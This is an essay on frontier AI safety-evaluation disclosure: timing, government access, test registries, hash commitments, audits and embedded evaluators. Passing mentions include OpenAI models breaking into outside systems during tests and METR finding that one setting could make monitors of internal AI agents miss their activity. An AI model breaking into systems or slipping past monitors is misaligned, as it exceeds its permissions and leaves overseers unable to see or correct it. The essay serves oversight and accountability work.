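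Publishing an evaluation on time doesn't help much if nobody can read it before they need to use it. The table of contents of the Mythos card lists sections up to page 245. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, spread a review of the card over several posts and left the chapter on cyberattacks for later, although the model's cyberattack abilities were the main reason Anthropic had restricted it. A buyer who must decide on launch day is unlikely to do better than a blogger who reads system cards closely.

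A short summary would help if it gave the result closest to each danger threshold and listed what had changed since the previous model, but it would have to be accurate. Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the Fable 5 card on 25 June, 16 days after the release. The summary had described the alignment risk (the risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", while the rating in the body of the card was "very low". The error overstated the risk, and most of the other corrections were small, but anyone who relied on the summary during those 16 days had the wrong rating.

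### A set time before release

If the developer publishes on day 46, outsiders have two weeks to challenge its reasoning, and customers can decide whether they want the model before their competitors are using it. Security teams can start preparing for the attacks the model makes easier.

In the example, users lose two weeks of a useful product only if the report is late. A developer that finishes it by day 46 can still launch on day 60. If the developer needs until day 60, the launch moves to day 74, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the same balance of harm and benefit as in the earlier delay calculation.

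Advance notice also leaves less time for testing unless outside evaluators start by day 18 instead of day 32. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests, but can't design new ones or rerun those that failed. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time, and the model may change in the meantime. The developer could address changes made after day 46 by adding a note on day 60 that lists them and the tests it has repeated.

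Competitors would also get two weeks' notice. They could bring forward a launch or cut their prices, but they couldn't train a frontier model in that time. Companies can't count on secrecy anyway. In March, after a data leak, Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos before Anthropic announced it. The objection is more convincing for details of how a company built its model, but a safety report can leave most of those out.

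### Do rules delay launches?

The best data on whether regulation delays AI models come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research group GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each model became available in the United States with when it became available in the EU and the UK.

| | EU | UK |
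|---|---|---|
| Releases that came later than in the US or never came | 11% | 7% |
| The same figure for Meta, the company with the highest rate | About 26% | About 15% |

The researchers found 68 delays and missing releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was held up in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation. So rules do sometimes delay launches, and the wait can be long. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, though software developers there could use it from the start. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider such delays when designing AI rules.

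However, the main cause of these delays was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Most of the delays had little to do with disclosing safety results. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or prevented any release, and no public release in the first five months of 2026 came late to the EU or the UK.

This is only partly reassuring about disclosure rules. The relevant parts of the AI Act applied for just the last ten months of the study, and regulators couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. The study would also record no delay if a developer postponed its launch everywhere to finish a report for European regulators or a system card for California, because Europeans and Americans would still get the model on the same day. To measure such a delay, researchers would need the launch dates companies originally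 planned, which they rarely publish.

### Telling the government first

If the company sends officials a confidential report on day 30, they learn the results ten days before the preview partners get the model. The officials can then ask for better safeguards, warn the operators of vulnerable systems or press the company to stagger the release. Because the report is confidential, the company gives its competitors no notice and can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

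The United States has a similar voluntary arrangement, although it gives the government access to the model itself. The White House established it in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), national security agencies lead a classified process to decide which models the order covers. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

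The length of that period was controversial. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. BGR says the period comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which happens on day 40 in the example.

| Length of government access | Access must begin | Effect on a preview planned for day 40 |
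|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 26 | None |
| 30 days | Day 10, when staff start using the model | None |
| 90 days | 50 days before training ends | Moves to day 90 if officials want the finished model for the whole period |

So a 30-day period need not delay this model if the company gives officials access as soon as its own staff start work, while a 90-day period could delay it by 50 days. A company that finished training closer to launch would have less time to fit in either period. TechTarget, a trade publication, warned that even a 30-day period could hold up businesses waiting for new models.

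This arrangement leaves the public knowing less. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. People outside the government therefore couldn't judge the quality of the framework's tests or see the results. Doctors were in a similar position when the FDA held the unpublished antidepressant trials.

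In the example, the public waits until day 90 for its version, so users are no better off than under a deadline after release. There's little reason for that delay, because the full report exists by day 30 and the developer then has a month before the general release to remove sensitive details and update the results. A confidential report is much easier to defend if the developer also publishes a public version on release day.

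### Publishing the plan first

With a registered plan, outsiders know on day 0 which tests the developer will run and which scores it will treat as dangerous. They can point out that a test is too easy while there is still time to replace it. On day 60, they can check the results against the plan. Until then, they learn nothing about how dangerous the model is, so this schedule does more to keep the developer's reporting honest than to get results out early.

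The plan should ideally be published before day 0, because developers test earlier versions during training. But that would tell competitors that a new model was coming, and perhaps which abilities its developer expected it to have. *Evaluation Cards* mentions that developers could avoid this by publishing only a hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Even a tiny change to the document produces a different string. The developer publishes the hash before testing and the plan on day 60, so anyone can confirm that the two match.

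A hash of the plan protects the company's secrets, but outsiders cannot criticise the plan in advance. The company could also register several plans and reveal only the one that suited its results, unless a registry or an outside auditor tracked how many it had registered.

### Fifty days inside the company

If the company publishes its results on release day, the public sees them 50 days after staff began using the model. Publishing two weeks before release shortens the wait to 36 days, and even the government waits 20 days for its confidential report. None of the five schedules guarantees that anyone outside the company will see test results before internal use begins.

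Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February and published the system card 42 days later, in April. Before giving staff access, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had never done before. The system card described troubling behaviour by early internal versions and weaknesses in Anthropic's safety processes that came to light after staff had used the model. A report written in February would have contained none of this. That is a good reason to write a second report later, but it doesn't justify having no report when staff start using the model.

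An AI model can cause harm before it is released, or even if it is never released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into outside systems during tests. According to OpenAI (2026), one of them was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use of the same model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse harmful requests. Staff may also let the model read private code or start training runs. A test of the public version, with its refusals and restricted tools, doesn't cover these conditions. Companies can also modify internal systems continuously, without version numbers or launch dates, so a rule triggered by a release may never apply to them. For example, Kwon and Casper found that regulators could enforce the Artificial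 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law, only when a company released a system externally.

In another 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of what developers should disclose about internal deployments. The proposal covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This seems right, because a model with access to the training system is no safer when the company also sells it to customers.

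| Subject | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; their share of the computing power used to run models internally |
| Use | What work they do; how long they run without human direction; how much of their work on training systems a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How staff monitor them; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors; results on tests of misaligned behaviour |
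| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; what the company will do if a model behaves badly |

If companies won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

- the worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned responses
- the main differences in ability between its internal and public models
- the safeguards on its internal models
- the proportion of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and how the reviews work

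The last of these is the most useful because it calls for a number, which would be hard to replace with reassuring prose. It is also the one a company might most want to keep private, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may belong in a confidential report.

Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. In the example, a powerful new model should trigger a report on about day 10. Under the 90-day rule alone, a company that had filed its previous report on day 9 could wait until day 99, more than a month after the general release. Prompt reporting therefore depends mostly on the significant-change rule, but the proposal leaves "significant change" for others to define.

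*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives a somewhat clearer rule. Whenever a developer puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, it should write a report arguing that this is safe. According to Charnock and colleagues, Maheshwari and colleagues would also let the length of a report depend on how much the risk has grown since the previous one. If little has changed, the company can mostly confirm its earlier argument. This reduces the company's work and spares regulators from searching a long report for a small change.

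Charnock and colleagues note that if a company revealed that it was suddenly devoting far more computing power to internal AI research, its competitors might speed up their own. The company could instead publish a rough summary and give the exact figures to regulators. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how much staff time reporting would take, but they expect most of the work to come when a company sets up its first report.

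More troublingly, companies may stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. Confidential reports reduce the embarrassment, but companies may still avoid looking because a regulator can act on what it reads. Requiring companies to answer a fixed list of questions, rather than report only the weaknesses they have found, should help, because a company that has never tested its monitors would have to admit it.

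### Separate versions for separate readers

Whenever they disclose results, developers need a way to handle details that are too dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues, in their work on outside evaluators, suggest removing such details when they aren't central to the results and sending the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security. Maheshwari and colleagues want information about insider threats, such as how an employee might misuse an internal model, to go mainly to regulators.

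These replies deal with most of the objection about dangerous detail, because readers need different amounts of detail. A government agency may need to know exactly how the model got into a test network. Preview partners need to know what it tends to do wrong on systems like theirs. For most other readers, the score, the threshold and a description of the test are enough. The versions can also come out on different days. In the example, the agency could get the full report on day 30, the partners a list of known failures on day 40, and the public its version by day 60.

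A company might remove findings because they are embarrassing and claim they are too dangerous to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work inside a company, describes a range of options from publishing nothing to detailed or continuing public reports. Near the secretive end, a company could publish only the purpose and dates of an assessment. Readers would then know that outsiders had looked for a particular danger, but not what they had found or whether the company had fixed it. The paper suggests that a contract could let a company block the findings while still requiring it to disclose the purpose and dates. A journalist or legislator could then ask why the findings were missing.

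An outsider who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can tell readers whether the redactions matter. In its August report on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, METR (2026) stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". A reader who trusts METR then knows that the hidden passages wouldn't have changed those conclusions. Developers could let an outside evaluator add a similar sentence to a system card, which would add about a line to a document that may exceed 200 pages.

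## How can outsiders check that disclosed results are true and complete?

An outsider who has read a company's unredacted report can tell the public whether the redactions matter. But if the company ran a test and never wrote it up, the result won't be in the unredacted report either. A missing result is harder to detect than a false one, because someone with access to the model can rerun a published test and get a different score, but they can't rerun a test they don't know about.

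### A public list of tests

Medicine dealt with missing results by registering trials before anyone knew their outcomes. A registry could do the same for AI safety evaluations, though none appears to exist yet. The table shows what an entry might contain, using the earlier invented example of a model that counts as dangerous if it succeeds at half of certain hacking tasks.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
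|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 14, issued by the registry | Anyone can count the entries and see which have no results |
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March, with a hash of its weights | The developer can't swap in a weaker version later |
| Tests | 200 tasks, 40 in each of five set-ups | The developer can't drop the tasks or set-ups that went badly |
| Threshold | Safe if the average score is below 43% | The developer can't move the line after seeing the score |
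| Elicitation budget | Two staff for two weeks, all available tools, refusals removed, one attempt per task | Readers can judge how hard the testers tried |
| Reporting rule | The average and all five scores, by release day or 1 June, whichever is earlier | The result falls due even if the company never releases the model |
| Log of changes | 9 March: replaced three broken tasks before scoring | The developer can make repairs, but not in secret |

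Suppose the developer has registered 14 tests of this model. On release day, the system card gives results for 11 of them, and the registry shows that the developer withdrew another because the test software didn't work. Two results are missing, and the registry entries show which dangers those tests covered. A journalist can ask about them by number. Software could list overdue results daily, as the TrialsTracker website does for drug trials.

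Developers constantly run automated tests while training a model, and a registry of thousands of routine checks would make the important tests hard to find. Registering only the tests that help decide a danger rating would be more sensible. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed three entries. The Cyber Range entry would have specified in advance that the model got sixteen tries at each scenario, and its log would have recorded the repair of the exposed logging service.

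A developer's most obvious way to cheat is to leave a test unregistered. Medical journals could enforce registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, but AI developers publish their own system cards. A law or a safety framework could instead require developers to cite only registered tests as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold. This would give developers a reason to register tests, but they could still run a test privately first and register it only if the model passed.

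To prevent that, an outsider could supply the test questions after the developer registers its plan. The developer could rehearse on similar questions, but it couldn't know its score in advance. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to keep an evaluator's questions or train on them, so that the evaluator can reuse them on the next model.

Someone also has to compare the registry with the published results. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years. It also cites research from several fields showing that scientists often depart from their registered plans without disclosing it, and that many plans are too vague to tell whether they were followed.

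Their software, RegCheck, is meant to speed up the comparison. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The program finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper, and a language model assesses whether they match. The user sees the passages word for word and can override the result. Cummins and colleagues designed RegCheck for the social and medical sciences and are still evaluating its performance. A version for AI evaluations would be useful, because few people will check a 200-page system card against a registry by hand.

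### What the existing standards leave out

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological risks. The criteria include reporting the model version, elicitation methods, number of runs, scores of human experts, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. For full marks, a developer must also state whether it set its thresholds before or after running the test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

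Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, all of which came out before STREAM.

Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. If a report doesn't say what evidence would have changed the conclusion, readers can't tell whether any result would have made the developer call the model dangerous.

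The reports also varied considerably. Google's met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting those met only partly, while Anthropic's met up to 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but Google was the only one to give labelled margins of error and the only one to leave out human experts' scores.

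Those omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and found that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. But a reader of Google's report would have had little idea that the model was near expert level.

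OpenAI's report shows how an accurate score can mislead. In it, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 did better, scoring 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI wrote its report.

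*Evaluation Cards* covers many more models and tests, most of them outside frontier safety. The project collects published results in one database and flags missing information. It had gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models by the time of the paper:

- For 96.5% of the model and test combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders' reports included these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers' never did.
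- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, so there was nothing to compare it with.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

Many of those disagreements could come from different prompts or tools rather than dishonesty, but so many settings are missing that a reader often can't tell.

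Neither standard deals with tests that a developer ran and didn't report, so a developer that ran ten tests and published seven could do very well under both. None of the 28 questions in the STREAM checklist is about unreported tests, and McCaslin and colleagues say that they assess how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are. The *Evaluation Cards* framework has a place for preregistration, but its database relies on separate registration systems for the plans themselves and includes only information likely to appear in published documents.

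Either standard could ask developers how many tests they ran that could have affected the danger rating, and how many of those they have reported. A developer that wanted to hide a result would then have to lie about it instead of leaving it out. Lying is a bigger step for most companies, and California's SB 53 makes false statements of this kind illegal.

### Registering a secret plan

A developer that wants to keep its test plan from competitors can publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the plan, as described earlier. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It takes five steps:

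1. The developer writes its plan, *P*.
2. It generates a long string of random characters, *r*, and attaches it to the plan.
3. It puts the combined text through a public formula called a hash function, *H*. SHA-256, a common one, turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters: *c* = *H*(*P*, *r*).
4. It sends *c* to the registry, which publishes it with a serial number and a time stamp. The plan and the random text stay secret.
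5. After the tests, the developer publishes *P* and *r*. Anyone can put them through the same formula and check that the answer is *c*.

The random text stops people from working out the plan from its fingerprint. Suppose a competitor knows the standard wording and is unsure only about the model's name, the threshold and the number of attempts. With 10 possible names, 100 thresholds and 20 numbers of attempts, there are 20,000 possible plans. A laptop could compute all their fingerprints in under a second and find the match. If the developer adds 128 random bits, each plan has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible fingerprints, far too many to try.

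If the fingerprints match at the end and the hash function is sound, the developer had that exact plan when the registry published *c*, because nobody could find a different text with the same fingerprint. The time stamp has to come from the registry or another outsider, since a company could backdate its own.

A match between a developer's registered test plan and its disclosed results doesn't show that the test was any good or that the developer reported the scores honestly. The developer could also have run the test before registering the plan.

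A match also doesn't rule out the earlier trick of registering several plans and revealing only one. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the developer registers ten plans for ten independent tests. The chance that the model passes at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

The developer could then reveal the plan for a test the model passed and withhold the others, and anyone who checked the fingerprint would find that it matched.

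This is why every fingerprint needs a serial number and the developer should be required to reveal the plan behind it by a fixed date. The registry could treat any plan still secret after that date as a failed test, so that the developer would gain nothing by hiding a bad result. If the plan contains something dangerous, such as details of a pathogen, the developer could reveal it to an auditor and publish a redacted version. The registry would also have to link subsidiaries' entries to their parent company, or a company could register spare plans through a subsidiary.

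Commitments are an old and well-understood tool, but no frontier developer seems to have used one to register a safety evaluation.

### Who can check the scores?

A registry helps outsiders find missing results, but to check whether the published ones are true, someone has to rerun the tests or inspect the developer's records. To rerun a test, they need the version of the model that the developer tested. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on outside access, want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer has replaced it, partly because the developer then can't publish only its best runs without being detected.

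| | Government testers | Contracted auditors | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the model before release, sometimes its reasoning and internal documents | From the model alone to nearly everything, depending on the contract | Systems, staff and records, much as an employee would have |
| Independence | No fee from the company, but access is mostly voluntary | The company usually chooses and pays them | They may be unpaid, but they work closely with the company's staff |
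| Right to publish | Up to the government and its agreement with the company | Usually a public summary, with the full report going to the board | Depends on the contract; companies have kept control over non-public details |
| Tried so far | Yes, repeatedly | At the lowest level | Two short visits, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI |

Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. But they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the companies, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of them work for organisations that could be hired as auditors, including METR and Apollo Research, so they aren't neutral. Their doubts about government capacity are still reasonable. Outsiders of every kind are also short of time, as the testing periods listed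 earlier show.

### What an auditor could catch

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Their estimates of cost and feasibility date from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Would it catch a hidden bad result? | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Probably not; auditors mostly take the company's word | Already tried |
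| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Often, in the areas the auditors sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Usually, unless the deception is very sophisticated | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, even against a company determined to deceive | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

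The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for detecting selective reporting. A level 1 auditor tests the model and reads what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits of this kind. A level 2 auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments, and checks that the model in use is the one the company tested. Brundage and colleagues say a level 2 audit can detect the cherry-picking of favourable results.

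They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. The companies that agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 could therefore get very different amounts of scrutiny, depending on what they ask for. Under a level 1 contract, a company could hide a bad result from its auditor almost as easily as from the public.

Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own methods and register them in advance. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

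Keeping auditors financially independent of the companies they audit is harder. Financial auditors have missed enormous frauds, including those at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame this partly on dependence on a few large clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence can be questioned if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were frontier developers paying equal fees would need at least seven of them to keep each one's share below 15%, and there may not be many more than seven. Brundage and colleagues want to move away from having companies pay their own auditors, and hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

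Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives would get the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would normally see only a summary, which the company would publish and the auditor would confirm is fair.

### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026, a METR employee became the first evaluator to work inside a frontier developer in this way, spending three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found that changing a single setting could cause the software to mislabel an agent's activity, making the monitors likely to miss it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day.

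In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to more visits when they had further questions. But they couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

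These visits show that the arrangement is practical and can turn up things that outsiders would miss. But neither was meant to check a system card against the company's test records. *Embedded Assessments* says evaluators should be able to read those records, so they could make this check, but no one has tried it yet.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them, or may hope to work for the company themselves. *Embedded Assessments* suggests rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Other industries already use resident inspectors, including American nuclear power, where regulators station at least two at every plant. A wait before changing jobs would be harder to impose in AI, where few people have the right skills.

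A company that decides when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects good results. Partly for this reason, *Embedded Assessments* recommends a continuous presence for evaluators, which Amodei has promised at Anthropic.

### The right to publish

In the arrangements tried so far, companies have kept some control over what evaluators can publish. When METR and Redwood conducted an investigation at OpenAI, they could describe its scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR could say whether the redactions mattered, which makes them less of a problem. The companies couldn't veto METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as a whole, but METR left out some supporting details without marking each omission.

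*Embedded Assessments* recommends that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and have the final say over its conclusions. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its own response, explaining which recommendations it rejects and why.

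The paper also discusses a much weaker option, the exit clause described earlier, which lets a company block a review's findings but not the news that the review took place. If a company hosted ten reviews and blocked the findings of the two that went badly, the public would get eight reports and two notices that a review had taken place. The reporting would still be selective, but readers could see where a report was missing, as they can when a registry entry is overdue.

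The notice is useful only if it is specific, as in "a review of agent monitoring, March 2027, findings withheld". *Embedded Assessments* acknowledges that some readers might even take the notice as a sign that all was well.

The clause could be worth accepting from a company that would otherwise refuse to admit any outside evaluators. The company would still receive the findings, and the contract could require evaluators to report serious ones to the board or, in extreme cases, to a government body. For a company that has already promised to host evaluators, the clause would mostly be a way to back out of that promise. It does not seem to have been put into practice yet.

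### Checking the company's logs against the registry

An auditor or an evaluator inside the company could make a registry far more reliable by comparing it with the company's internal logs. Suppose the logs show 100 tests that should be in the registry, and the company left out five. Software could probably check all 100, so there would be little reason to take a sample. An auditor who did check a random sample of 20 would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five missing tests, and a sample of 50 would raise the chance to 97%.

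The auditor would then need to check whether the logs are complete. One way to find hidden activity is to account for all the computing power a company has used. But a safety test may need only a few hours of computing, which is easy to miss because a frontier developer uses so much. In the level 3 audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors look for undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, so they could miss a small test. Auditors would expect to find small hidden jobs only at level 4, and nobody can yet carry out a level 4 audit.

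For now, the best evidence of a hidden test may come from the people who ran it. Evaluators who can interview staff privately have some chance of hearing about it, especially if the law protects employees who speak up.
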